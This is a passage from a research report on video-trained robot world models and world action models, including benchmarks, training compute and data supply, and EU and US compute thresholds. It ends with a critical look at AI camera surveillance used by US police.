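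On a single graphics card, V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action, while Cosmos took four minutes and tried only a tenth as many candidates. Per candidate, V-JEPA 2-AC's latent prediction was therefore about 150 times as fast as Cosmos's video generation. For a task of 18 steps, V-JEPA 2-AC needs nearly five minutes of computing and Cosmos needs more than an hour. Cosmos might have done better if it had tried as many candidates as V-JEPA 2-AC, but each action would then have taken 40 minutes to choose.

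Neither comparison isolates the effect of video training, because Octo copies behaviour instead of planning and Cosmos was trained on more video than V-JEPA 2. Measuring what the million hours of video contributed would require running the same planner with an encoder trained only on still images.

The planner was also sensitive to the camera's position. Its commands refer to directions relative to the robot's base, but the base is often out of view, so the model must infer which way the arm will move. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked throughout their experiments. A household robot might need the same adjustment if its owner moved the camera.

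### Faster search and longer plans

In later JEPA work, *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains one network both to propose likely actions and to predict their results, so the search no longer starts from random movements. Compared with earlier JEPA planners, it planned 32.3 times as fast and raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on contact-heavy tasks and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. A speed-up of that size would cut V-JEPA 2-AC's planning time from 16 seconds to about half a second.

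H-JEPA, which AMI Labs released in October 2026, plans at several levels, an idea that LeCun, the company's chair, proposed in 2022. 字母榜's *反对Agent，反对RSI，杨立昆新模型反对当下一切AI叙事* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, illustrates this with a trip from Beijing to Shanghai, in which a traveller first decides to take the train, then works out how to get to the station, and only then thinks about which foot to move. Each level of H-JEPA has its own encoders and predictor, and higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. The top level sets a rough target, which becomes the goal for the level below, and the bottom level chooses the movements. A single-level planner has to chain together many small predictions, so its errors build up and the number of possible sequences grows rapidly.

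The extra levels reportedly raised success in simulated mazes from 18% to 73%. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit from a two-level planner that LeCun also worked on. The upper level proposes nearby states that look reachable, and the lower level finds the actions that lead to them. Across simulated navigation and handling tasks, performance was 135% higher than with a single level.

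If these gains carry over to real robots, people will no longer need to supply a picture of every intermediate goal. But both experiments compare planners with more and fewer levels, so they show the benefit of hierarchy, not of video training. Planning in a maze is also much easier than planning in a kitchen, because a maze has fixed walls and few surprises.

### World action models

V-JEPA 2-AC tests many candidate actions and keeps the best. A world action model avoids most of that search by predicting future video and the robot's actions together. NVIDIA defines a world action model as a robot controller that starts from a pretrained video model or world model. The main alternative, a vision-language-action model, starts from a model trained to produce text about images or video. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* that vision-language-action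 models handle new meanings well but struggle with physical motions they were not trained on. A model trained to predict video might already be able to predict fairly well what those motions look like.

*Video Prediction Policy 2* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, VPP2, from the Chinese company Robotera and several universities. The researchers started with Wan 2.1, a general video generator with 14 billion parameters, and trained it further on clips of people and robots handling objects. Each clip covers one complete step, such as picking up a cup, and has a caption specifying which hand moves, which object it handles and how. They then taught the model to predict the next eight seconds in a single pass, instead of removing noise over many rounds. A second, smaller network uses that prediction to produce two seconds of motor commands. The cycle takes about 0.22 seconds,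 so the robot doesn't have to stop and wait.

VPP2 is only partly an example of dense video training. While learning complete steps, the model received 49 frames from each clip. That is dense for a clip of one or two seconds, but only about four frames a second for the longest, 12-second clips. The eight-second predictions that guide the robot contain 17 frames, or about two a second, so a falling glass could hit the floor between one frame and the next.

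### Trials of the 2026 systems

Guo and colleagues tested VPP2 on a real two-armed ALOHA robot without training it on the test tasks, though its training data included recordings from ALOHA robots. VPP2 succeeded in 58.5% of trials across ten kinds of task, compared with 40.0% for π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, and 20.5% for Fast-WAM, another world action model. VPP2 did best on nine of the ten kinds of task.

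Robotera's own real-robot result for VPP2 is the most informative among the 2026 systems. Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde VPP2 de Robotera domine RoboDojo* (2026) notes that no independent group has confirmed the figures. Robotera has published the code, so other laboratories can try to confirm them.

Runway, a company known for video generators, released its world action model Praxis-1 in November 2026. Anyone can download the weights and adapt them for commercial use, including on new robots, without Runway's approval. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports a success rate of 46.2% over 1,200 episodes of RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks from NVIDIA. FLUX 3 Action scored 42.9%, a Cosmos 3 model 36.8% and π0.5 28.0%. The standard error of the difference between Praxis-1 and FLUX is about two points, so chance could explain that lead, but not the lead over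 π0.5. Runway also fine-tuned Praxis-1 for a Google robot that was absent from its training data. The model then scored 80.0% on another simulated test, compared with 52.4% for the robot's original controller.

There is less evidence on how Praxis-1 performs on real machines. When Runway announced the model in September, it published videos from three robotics companies but no success rates. Runway later reported that, after 30 minutes of examples, a humanoid from Noble Machines cleared a disordered pile of planks in six of ten attempts (O'Shei, 2026, *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*). With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

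Skild AI's S1 takes in one video of a person doing a new task and attempts the task immediately, without any change to its weights. According to company figures reported in Le Fil Robotique's *Skild AI utilise l'IA physique de NVIDIA pour apprendre de nouvelles tâches* (2026), S1 completed 66% of the individual steps in new multi-step tasks, while a comparable system completed 9%. In one test, a robot began repotting a plant on its own 11 minutes after Skild recorded the demonstration. Skild hasn't identified the other system or published an independent protocol. The result shows that a robot can follow a video, but not that training on video made this possible.

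There is little evidence to assess for some other systems. NVIDIA announced GR00T 2, its new foundation model for robots, at a conference on 9 November, but does not seem to have published success rates from real trials. 1X's *From Video to Action* describes a humanoid that works out its movements from generated video and rejects any video whose movements it could not perform. The demonstrations show that the method can run on a real robot, but 1X chose them, so they don't show how often the method fails.

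### What did the video contribute?

The ideal experiment would take two controllers, identical except that only one had already been trained on video, train both on the same robot data, and run both on the same robot. No published trial of the systems above does this, but several come close.

Pai, Achenbach and colleagues compared a controller built on a video model with one built on a vision-language model. The video-based one needed about a tenth as much robot data and learned twice as fast. This is the best evidence that training on video reduces the need for robot data, but it isn't conclusive, because the starting models differ in design as well as training data, and the video model also learned from captions.

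Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) varies the amount and type of video used before the same kind of fine-tuning, then measures how far from its target a robot places an object. With 1,000 hours of video, the error was 16.1 cm for ordinary web video and 16.0 cm for video of remotely operated robots, a difference well within the margin of error. Runway concludes that web video can replace robot video at this stage of training. *Runway Praxis-1* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports a less encouraging result from the same graph. With only ten hours of video, the error was about 18 cm, so a hundred times as much video reduced it by only about a ninth. An error of 16 cm is also more than the width of most mugs, and the two kinds of video may have matched partly because the model had not learned to place things precisely from either.

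Starting from a video generator does not guarantee good robot performance. Fast-WAM used the same 14-billion-parameter generator as VPP2, and Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it on the ALOHA recordings from VPP2's training set, but it succeeded only about half as often as π0.5, which starts from a vision-language model. VPP2's advantage over Fast-WAM probably comes largely from its extra training on captioned clips of people and robots handling things. That training raised the share of robot instructions that Wan 2.1 followed in its generated videos from 4% to 90%. This suggests that relevant video matters more than a large general collection, but the size of the clips' effect is uncertain because an AI judge scored the videos and because VPP2 and Fast-WAM also connect video to action differently.

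Other experiments show the value of training on action data and robot video. NVIDIA trained two versions of Cosmos 3 as robot controllers with the same recipe, data and computing power. One version had already trained on action data from many kinds of machine, and it scored 36.8% on RoboLab, compared with 28.1% for the other. The difference in earlier training data is a simpler explanation for this gap than the architecture, which NVIDIA credits. *OpenWAM*, a Stanford project, argues that most systems' design choices are hard to compare because they change the video model, the training signal and the way actions connect to video all at once. In its own tests, further training on robot video helped.

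The company Dyna Robotics ran the largest test of human video. gmagazine reports that Dyna trained versions of its Dyna-2 model on between 1,000 and a million hours of first-person video. Performance improved predictably with more video, including on robot data the model had not seen, and the company traced the benefit to video prediction. If this result holds up, developers could improve robots by filming people instead of operating machines by remote control. Dyna has announced no public weights, so outsiders can't yet check the result.

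Video training probably reduces the amount of robot data a developer needs, but it is less clear that it produces skills that training on robot data could not. None of these experiments varied the frame rate.

### Reliability

A robot that succeeds six times in ten may be useful in a warehouse where someone can tidy up after it, but that rate would be unacceptable near a stove or a child. Long jobs make the problem worse. If a robot completes each step 66% of the time, as S1 does on new tasks, and can't recover from mistakes, it will finish a three-step job only 29% of the time. Even at 99% per step, it would finish a 30-step job only 74% of the time. Real results may be better because robots can sometimes try again, but not if the first failure breaks something.

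Success rates also leave out the information most relevant to safety. A robot that stops short of a cup and one that knocks boiling water off the counter both count as failures. Few of these trials report what happened after a failure, how much force the arm used or whether a person had to step in.

Developers ran or reported all the real-robot trials of the 2026 systems themselves. Shared benchmarks partly address this problem, but 冀 cites a survey of 102 public benchmarks in which some of the builders competed on their own benchmarks. Video-trained robots need a test as large as the one in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which sets a better standard for real robots. The study's researchers doubted how much of the field's success came from broad pretraining, so they put models trained on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations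 through 1,800 controlled real-world trials.

### Unfamiliar settings

A robot controller can score highly in familiar settings and still fail most of the time when the task changes. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, π0.5 scored 96.9%, but it scored only 11.0% when testers moved the objects or changed the instruction. Under the same changes, VPP2 fell from 98.8% to 45.0%. In another test, which recombined familiar objects, layouts and goals, VPP2 scored 63.9%, but three other video-based controllers scored between 6% and 11%, below π0.5's 26.8%. Guo and colleagues believe that training a video model to produce actions can damage its ability to generalise. To prevent this, they froze or only lightly adjusted VPP2's video network during early action training.

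*RoboDojo* (2026) tests robot controllers in simulation and on real robots, and includes instructions unlike those in training. The table gives success rates, in percent, on RoboDojo's 42 simulated two-armed tasks. Guo and colleagues had trained VPP2 further for this benchmark. GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's general-purpose model.

| Type of task | VPP2 | GPT-6 Astra | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scenes | 46.4 | 32.7 | 14.9 |
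| Randomised scenes | 12.6 | 28.3 | 1.4 |
| Precise movements | 35.2 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Long tasks | 37.0 | 8.3 | 14.7 |
| Tasks that need memory | 55.6 | 38.7 | 4.7 |
| New kinds of instruction | 4.1 | 31.0 | 1.7 |

VPP2 had the best overall average, at 32.3%, compared with 22.5% for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model. But GPT-6 Astra did more than twice as well as VPP2 in randomised scenes and nearly eight times as well on new kinds of instruction. Video training seems to have helped VPP2 most with the details of movement, while broad knowledge and reasoning seem to have helped GPT-6 Astra more when the situation changed.

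Guo and colleagues combined planning and control by having a vision-language model watch the scene and choose each next step for VPP2 to carry out. On five selected groups of tasks, average success rose from 27.6% to 57.6%, and success at stacking blocks as instructed rose from 10% to 52%. For AI risk, this pairing deserves more attention than either model alone, because a general-purpose model doesn't need to learn fine motor control from video if it can direct a controller that already has.

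Tests in ordinary surroundings are still rare. For the Kempner Institute's *Large Video Planner*, people outside the project proposed 100 tasks in their own surroundings, such as pulling out a tissue or opening a gate. In 59.3% of cases, the model generated a video that showed the task being completed, compared with 39.3% for the next-best model. These rates don't measure whether a robot could carry out the tasks, though the researchers also ran the system on two real robot arms.

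### How much robot data is still needed

Developers often advertise how little data a robot needs for a new task. Praxis-1 attempted the planks after 30 minutes of examples, and Ye and colleagues adapted their model to a new robot with 30 minutes of recorded play. Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 averaged 59% on ten short tasks after one demonstration lasting a few seconds, and 83% after five minutes of task data, as Le Fil Robotique also reports. Skild estimates that one video is worth about 380 training examples, or 50 to 100 hours of data collection.

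These figures exclude the data used to train the base model. More than 80% of VPP2's data came from two-armed robots or from first-person recordings of people, including nearly every good public robot dataset its developers could find. The Stanford project used over 10,000 hours of robot video. 1X trained its model on web video, then on first-person footage, and finally on logs from its own humanoid. V-JEPA 2 remains the best evidence that a small amount of robot data can be enough, but its 62 hours came from the same type of arm it later controlled, and the result was only slow handling of cups and boxes.

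The shortage of robot data is therefore easing, but it hasn't disappeared. In 冀's article, Zhu Jun, who founded the Chinese video company Shengshu, compares the data to a pyramid. Internet video forms the base and teaches models that cups don't float upwards. Robot recordings form the tip and show whether a particular grip will slip or a given force will break the cup. A developer with access to a good base model now needs much less robot data for each new task, and open weights give many more people that access.

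## How much compute and data dense video training would take

A large developer can already afford to train a model on a million hours of dense video, and NVIDIA used nearly that much footage for *Cosmos 3*. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a million hours would take somewhat more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4. Enough video exists for runs thousands of times larger, so compute will probably limit developers well before the supply of footage does. Recordings of actions are much scarcer than video.

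### The basic sum

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Here *C* is the total compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes two FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approximation. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so for them *N* counts only the parameters that a token uses.

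Training a model with 100 billion parameters on a million hours of video at 24 frames a second would take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for one pass through the footage. This assumes 576 visual tokens per frame, the number implied by the totals in Hwang and colleagues' study. The footage would contain 86 billion frames, or about 50 trillion tokens. Sampling one frame every five seconds would reduce the token count and the compute by a factor of 120.

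Compression affects the compute estimate almost as much as the frame rate does. In *Cosmos 3*, one token covers a 32-by-32 block of pixels across four frames. The table shows how much compute it would take to train the same 100-billion-parameter model on a million hours of video under different schemes.

| Video input | Tokens per second | Total tokens (trillions) | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
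| 24 frames a second, 576 tokens each | 13,824 | 50 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| The same, with every four frames merged | 3,456 | 12 | 7.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Cosmos 3 compression, 720p | about 5,400 | 19 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Cosmos 3 compression, 480p | 2,340 | 8.4 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ |
| One frame every five seconds, 576 tokens each | 115 | 0.4 | 2.5 × 10²³ |

Compressing video in time saves compute but can lose fast motion. The video generators in the earthquake experiment could not follow shaking faster than about half their compressed frame rate. A developer who wants a model to learn about impacts may therefore need more time steps, which take more compute.

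The rule also leaves out most of the compute used for attention, which grows with the square of the number of tokens in a clip and so matters more for long videos than for short texts. The larger Cosmos 3 model, Super, has 64 layers, each with 64 attention heads of size 128, and takes in up to 74,000 tokens at once. For a clip that fills this window, attention adds about 4.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token to the rule's 1.9 × 10¹¹. The longest clips take more than three times the rule's estimate, but the error shrinks quickly for shorter ones.

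### What developers have spent

NVIDIA publishes enough detail for an estimate. Super's video generator has about 32 billion parameters. It trained on 17.86 trillion tokens, then on another 1.9 trillion in the stage that introduced actions. Together, the two stages took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule. The tokens in the first stage would be enough for about 900,000 hours of 720p video at 24 frames a second. This is only a rough equivalent, because the real mixture also included still images and lower resolutions.

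Most other developers of video generators publish less. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute used to train AI models, cites a reported figure of slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Movie Gen. It estimates that training OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP each, but labels all three estimates speculative. It inferred them from the videos' quality and the two companies' computing resources, which is weak evidence because better data or methods can also improve quality. Epoch AI thinks the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance are probably below 10²⁵ FLOP but can't rule out a higher figure.

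The table compares these systems with two language models and with the studies that added video to language models. The figures for Movie Gen, GPT-4 and Grok-3 come from Epoch AI, and the others come from applying the rule to published model sizes and token counts.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues, video stage | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Tong and colleagues, text and video | 9 × 10²¹ |
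| Cosmos 3 Nano | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Movie Gen | just under 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Worked example at 24 frames a second | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |

Grok-3, released in February 2025, took about 15 times as much compute to train as the worked example. It was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI's trend implies about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Developers of today's leading language models could therefore probably afford to train on a large amount of dense video if they thought it worth the money.

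There is little evidence about whether a model would keep improving at the scale of the worked example, which is about 3,000 times as large as the run by Tong and colleagues and 45,000 times as large as the one by Hwang and colleagues. In the run by Hwang and colleagues, gains on image and video tests levelled off early. That may be because the model was too small to learn more, and a model 60 times the size might keep learning.

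### Whether vision needs more data than language

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more data. Scaling laws describe how the best choice changes as compute grows. Researchers find these laws by training models of several sizes with the same total compute, noting which size gives the lowest error, and repeating this with more compute. The best model size grows roughly as *C*ᵃ and the best number of tokens as *C*ᵇ, where *C* is the total compute and *a* and *b* add up to one. A higher *b* means more of any extra compute should go into data.

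| Study and type of data | Model size (*a*) | Data (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, text | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Tong and colleagues, images | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues, text, mixture of experts | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Tong and colleagues, images, mixture of experts | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Wu and colleagues, text | about 0.65 | about 0.35 |
| Wu and colleagues, images with text, 0.1 per text token | 0.69 | 0.31 |
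| Wu and colleagues, images with text, 0.3 per text token | 0.62 | 0.38 |

In the first two rows, a budget 1,000 times as large calls for 39 times as much text but 78 times as much visual data. Tong and colleagues calculate that a model with 100 billion parameters needs 14 times as much visual data per unit of text as a model with one billion, and a model with a trillion needs 51 times as much. A single model can't be the best size for both, so its developer must either give it too little visual data or use extra compute on text. The gap is narrower for mixture-of-experts models, whose exponents give increases of only about five-fold and ten-fold in the same calculation.

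Given these exponents, the worked example seems a reasonable size for a real run. A common rule of thumb for text is 20 tokens per parameter. If a model with one billion parameters needs that many for both text and visual data, then by the exponents in the first two rows of the table, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 3.6 trillion text tokens and 50 trillion visual tokens. However, the 20 tokens per parameter for visual data is a guess, and the 50 trillion estimate would change in proportion to it.

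It is also a long extrapolation. The scaling experiments went up to about 10²¹ FLOP. Tong and colleagues measured visual error on still images, even though the training data included video at one frame a second. Neighbouring frames in dense video are nearly identical, so the model probably learns less from each extra token than from a token of a new image. Dense video may therefore need even more tokens for the same gain, but no published scaling law covers it.

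Wu and colleagues found a much weaker effect when they trained mixture-of-experts models from scratch on text and images, without video. As the share of image data rose, the best allocation of compute shifted modestly towards more tokens, but even at the highest share it was only slightly more weighted towards data than the allocation for text. The task may explain part of the difference. Tong's models had to generate images, while Wu's were tested only on understanding them, which takes far less detail. If so, a video generator would need much more data than a language model that only takes video as input.

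Wu and colleagues also estimated that, to match the text error of a model trained only on text, a model trained on both text and image data needs 4.7% more total compute with 0.1 image-data tokens per text token, and 16.9% more with 0.3. Keeping all the text and adding the image data would have taken 10% and 30% more compute. The image data therefore replaced some of the text training, perhaps because it included captions and articles as well as pictures.

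### How much video exists

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, and projects that language models will use all of it between 2026 and 2032. It estimates the stock of video at about 1,350 trillion text-token equivalents, or 2.6 times the raw text of the indexed web. Text-token equivalents measure the useful information in the video, which is very different from the number of visual tokens a model would process.

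The video figure is very uncertain. *Will we run out of data?* starts, in an appendix, from the 500 hours of video uploaded to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. It assumes ten years of uploads at that rate, values each second at 30 text tokens, and divides by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic. These inputs give about 4,000 trillion tokens, whereas the figure of 1,350 trillion would require about ten tokens a second. The value of 30 is a midpoint between three tokens per image, from a study of how much information images carry, and the hundreds that image encoders typically use. The appendix also raises the possibility that nearly all the useful information is in the speech, which would mean at most four or five tokens a second.

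Ten years of uploads at 500 hours a minute comes to about 2.6 billion hours, or 2,600 times the million hours in the worked example. Training the 100-billion-parameter model once on all of it at 24 frames a second would take about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 170 times the compute used for Grok-3. At one frame every five seconds, it would take only about 1.4 times as much as Grok-3. Nobody is close to running short of dense video, although language model developers may run short of text.

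But much of that footage is not very useful. NVIDIA's 3 billion source videos yielded only 347.7 million usable clips, nearly all of them from YouTube according to the model card for *Cosmos 3*. Developers may also lack permission to use what they can download. Willison (2024), in *Leaked Documents Show Nvidia Scraping ‘A Human Lifetime’ of Videos Per Day*, summarises a 404 Media report on how NVIDIA staff collected YouTube videos for the first Cosmos model. If a lifetime is 80 years, a lifetime of video per day is about 700,000 hours, and collecting a million hours at that rate would take less than two days. Courts or video platforms could restrict the supply long before the footage ran out.

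### The supply of recorded actions

Only 5,400 of the 61,300 hours of action-labelled data in *Cosmos 3* come from robots, as much video as YouTube receives in 11 minutes. The rest is footage of people's hands (41,300 hours), footage of driving (10,000 hours) and ordinary video in which software has estimated the camera's movement (4,600 hours). The robot data is narrow, because about four-fifths of it comes from machines made by one company, AgiBot. UR arms, which are common in factories, contribute 35 hours.

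NVIDIA's labels also leave out the motor commands that produced each movement. NVIDIA records how the camera, hand or gripper moved between frames so that it can combine data from machines with different controls. Two pushes that move a crate the same distance get the same label, even if one took twice the force.

Robot recordings are scarce mainly because each hour requires a robot and usually a person to operate it. A thousand robots working eight hours a day could record a million hours in 125 days, so a rich company could close much of the gap. Filming people's hands, as Dyna Robotics has done, is cheaper, but that footage doesn't record force either.

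Training on recorded actions takes little compute. Super's second stage processed about a tenth as many tokens as its first, and actions made up a quarter of the second stage's mixture. The robot stage of V-JEPA 2 was far smaller. By the rule, training its 300-million-parameter planning network for one pass through 62 hours of recordings takes less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a thousand passes would take less than 10²¹. Once someone has released a good video model, a small laboratory can afford the compute to turn it into a planner.

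### Running a model in real time

A planner also needs compute every time it predicts. Cosmos 3 Super takes about 55 seconds to generate a video on eight NVIDIA H200 processors, and about three minutes on two. The default clip lasts 7.9 seconds, so generation on eight processors is about seven times slower than real time. Eight processors would take about 12 hours to generate a clip for each of the 800 candidate actions in one round of V-JEPA 2's search.

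Super is slow partly because it removes noise from the whole clip over dozens of rounds, and the compute required rises in proportion to the number of rounds. Longer or higher-resolution clips need even more, since doubling the length can nearly quadruple the compute used for attention. VPP2 avoids most of this compute by making coarse predictions in a single pass, and latent prediction avoids generating the frames at all.

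In *World models*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the difference between predicting well and predicting usefully under such limits the "computational usability gap". They argue that developers should judge a world model by how much it improves a machine's actions for each unit of compute. They suggest adjusting how far ahead the model predicts to the level of risk, and dividing the work among the machine, nearby computers and data centres. A factory robot with a reliable connection could use a much larger model than a drone that has to carry its own processor. But a delayed prediction may be worse than none if a person has stepped into the robot's path.

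### Legal compute thresholds

European Union law uses two thresholds for training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the training content, among other duties. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

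Cosmos 3, Movie Gen, Sora and Veo generate video from text and almost certainly exceed the lower threshold. If Epoch AI's guesses are right, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 also exceed the higher one, while Movie Gen falls just short.

Cosmos 3 Super could fall on either side of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The figure of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Super leaves out the training of the language model it was built on and most of the compute used for attention. The Act counts cumulative compute, so the language model's training probably belongs in the total. Recent language models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens, and training a model of this size on 30 trillion would add about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would bring the total to about 10²⁵ before adding the missing attention compute. This matters because anyone can download Super, and the Act exempts developers of open models from some duties only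 if the model poses no systemic risk.

California's threshold is higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in September 2025, covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. No published estimate puts a video generator above 10²⁶ FLOP. The worked example would exceed that amount with about 3.3 million hours of footage instead of one million. A leading language model may already exceed it, in which case adding video would not change the model's legal status.

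Compute is a poor guide to what a video-trained model can do in the physical world. The worked example is well above the EU's higher threshold, but merging every four frames brings the same model and footage below it. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu notes that the general-purpose rules exclude specialised models that lack general capabilities, even above 10²³ FLOP. A robot planner that outputs only movements might therefore fall outside those rules however much video it was trained on, and only rules based on where a system is used would cover it.

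## Surveillance and military systems in use

Police in the United States already use AI to search camera footage for people who fit a description, and some cameras follow passers-by automatically. The documented cases don't show that these systems learned from dense video. In laboratory tests, video training has helped models recognise movements and predict what someone will do a second later. These abilities still fall far short of picking out an attacker in a crowd.

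### From a camera feed to an alert

An automated surveillance system can do up to six jobs:

1. Detection finds the people and vehicles in each frame.
2. Tracking links these detections into paths. The software predicts where each person should be in the next frame and looks for the closest match.
3. Re-identification matches a person who leaves one camera's view and appears in another's, by comparing features such as clothing, build or gait.
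4. Action recognition labels what someone is doing, such as running or climbing a fence.
5. Plain-language search ranks footage by how well it fits a typed description.
6. Anticipation predicts what someone will do next.

Detecting a person requires little information about motion, since one frame usually shows whether someone is there, but tracking them requires much more. At 24 frames a second, someone walking at 1.4 metres a second moves about 6 cm between frames. If the frames are five seconds apart, the person moves 7 metres, and someone else may be standing in the predicted spot. A tracker therefore needs dense video when it runs, but it doesn't necessarily have to be trained on it.

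For the last three jobs, Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with other models. Scores are in percent.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Comparison model | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising simple actions with objects | 75.3 | Perception Encoder (images) | 55.4 |
| Recognising simple actions with objects | 75.3 | InternVideo (video) | 69.7 |
| Answering questions about video, seven tests | 52.3 | Perception Encoder (images) | 49.1 |
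| Anticipating kitchen actions | 39.7 | PlausiVL (language model) | 27.6 |

The 20-point lead in action recognition probably overstates the benefit of video, because the encoders learned from different data and V-JEPA 2's training video included clips from the collection used in the test. The question-answering comparison is fairer, because Assran and colleagues attached each encoder to the same language model and trained it on the same 18 million examples. V-JEPA 2's lead there was small overall but reached about six points on one test of timing. Question answering is the closest of these tests to plain-language search, although answering a question about one clip is easier than finding it in thousands of hours of footage.

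Assran and colleagues did not test detection, tracking or re-identification. Google's video generator Veo 3, which can do some visual tasks without special training, provides a little evidence on detection. Clark notes in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430* that Veo 3 did well at finding edges but much less well at outlining objects or locating key points, such as a person's joints. A police force would probably gain little by replacing a purpose-built detector with a model like Veo 3.

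### Anticipating the next action

The kitchen test uses 100 hours of video from cameras worn by people cooking in 45 kitchens. V-JEPA 2 receives about four seconds of video, at eight frames a second, ending one second before a new action starts. A small network trained on labelled examples then uses V-JEPA 2's output to rank 3,568 possible actions, each a verb and a noun, such as "wash sink".

The score, mean-class recall-at-5, counts a prediction as correct if the right action is among the model's top five guesses. It averages the success rates for each kind of action, so rare actions count as much as common ones. Suppose cooks wash something 90 times and grate cheese ten times, and the model's guesses include the right action for 81 of the washes and two of the gratings. It succeeds 83 times out of 100, but its score is the average of 90% and 20%, or 55%.

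V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7, which means its five guesses included the right action about 40% of the time, averaged across kinds of action. Five random guesses would succeed about 0.14% of the time. PlausiVL, the previous best model, scored 27.6 despite having eight times as many parameters. V-JEPA 2 gained eight points on verbs but only about three on nouns, which fits the idea that video training mainly helped with movement.

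The test conditions are also favourable. Assran and colleagues chose part of V-JEPA 2's training video for its similarity to several datasets, including the training portion of the one used in this test. The test video comes from cameras worn on cooks' heads, which show the hands up close, while a street camera usually looks down from a distance. Accuracy falls when the model has to predict more than a second ahead, and a security guard could do very little within a second, although a car could start braking.

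Predicting a movement is also different from predicting its purpose. In one failure, V-JEPA 2 predicted that the cook would put down a packet of spices, but the packet contained tea. A surveillance system could similarly predict correctly that someone reaching into a jacket will take out an object, but be wrong about whether it is a phone or a gun.

### Why most alarms about rare threats are false

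Suppose a million people walk past a city's cameras, ten of them are attackers, and a detector catches 99% of attackers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average it catches 9.9 attackers and raises about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that a flagged person is an attacker is

*P*(attacker | alarm) = 9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. If each alarm took five minutes to check, the false ones would take more than 800 hours.

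Catching every attacker would hardly change this, because it would mean only 0.1 more attackers caught on average. The false alarm rate is what matters. Halving it would still leave 5,000 false alarms, and it would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half of all alarms to be real. None of V-JEPA 2's results suggests that video training brings a detector anywhere near that rate.

Most of what police cameras record is irrelevant, even when police are looking for things much more common than the attackers in the example. Reason's *San Jose's Creepy and Deeply Intrusive ALPR Camera System Is Unconstitutional* (2026) describes a lawsuit over the Californian city's licence plate cameras. According to the complaint, about 0.25% of some 360 million images taken in 2024, or about 900,000, matched a police list, which covered stolen cars and missing people as well as suspects. That rate is 250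 times the rate of attackers in the example.

A match is much more likely to be right when an officer searches after a crime and already has a time, a place and a description, because the officer is choosing among far fewer people. The main danger in that case is that the officer treats a lookalike as a suspect.

### Police cameras in the United States

Many of the best-documented cases involve Flock Safety, an American company whose cameras record passing vehicles. Thousands of police agencies in 49 states can search its data, according to Fortune (2026).

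Search records are the strongest evidence that police also use the cameras to look for people. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that officers did this at least hundreds of times, searching for descriptions such as "person on skateboard". Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras, and some included race or signs of a person's politics. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) describes 1,200 logs in which officers gave loitering as their reason for pulling footage of people in cars and on foot.

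Reporters have also watched the cameras at work, because Flock left some live feeds exposed. *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account in which a camera zoomed in on a man on rollerblades and followed him along a bike path. He appeared on another camera minutes later. This confirms that a single camera can track a person, but the reporters recognised him on the second camera themselves, so it doesn't show that the software can re-identify people.

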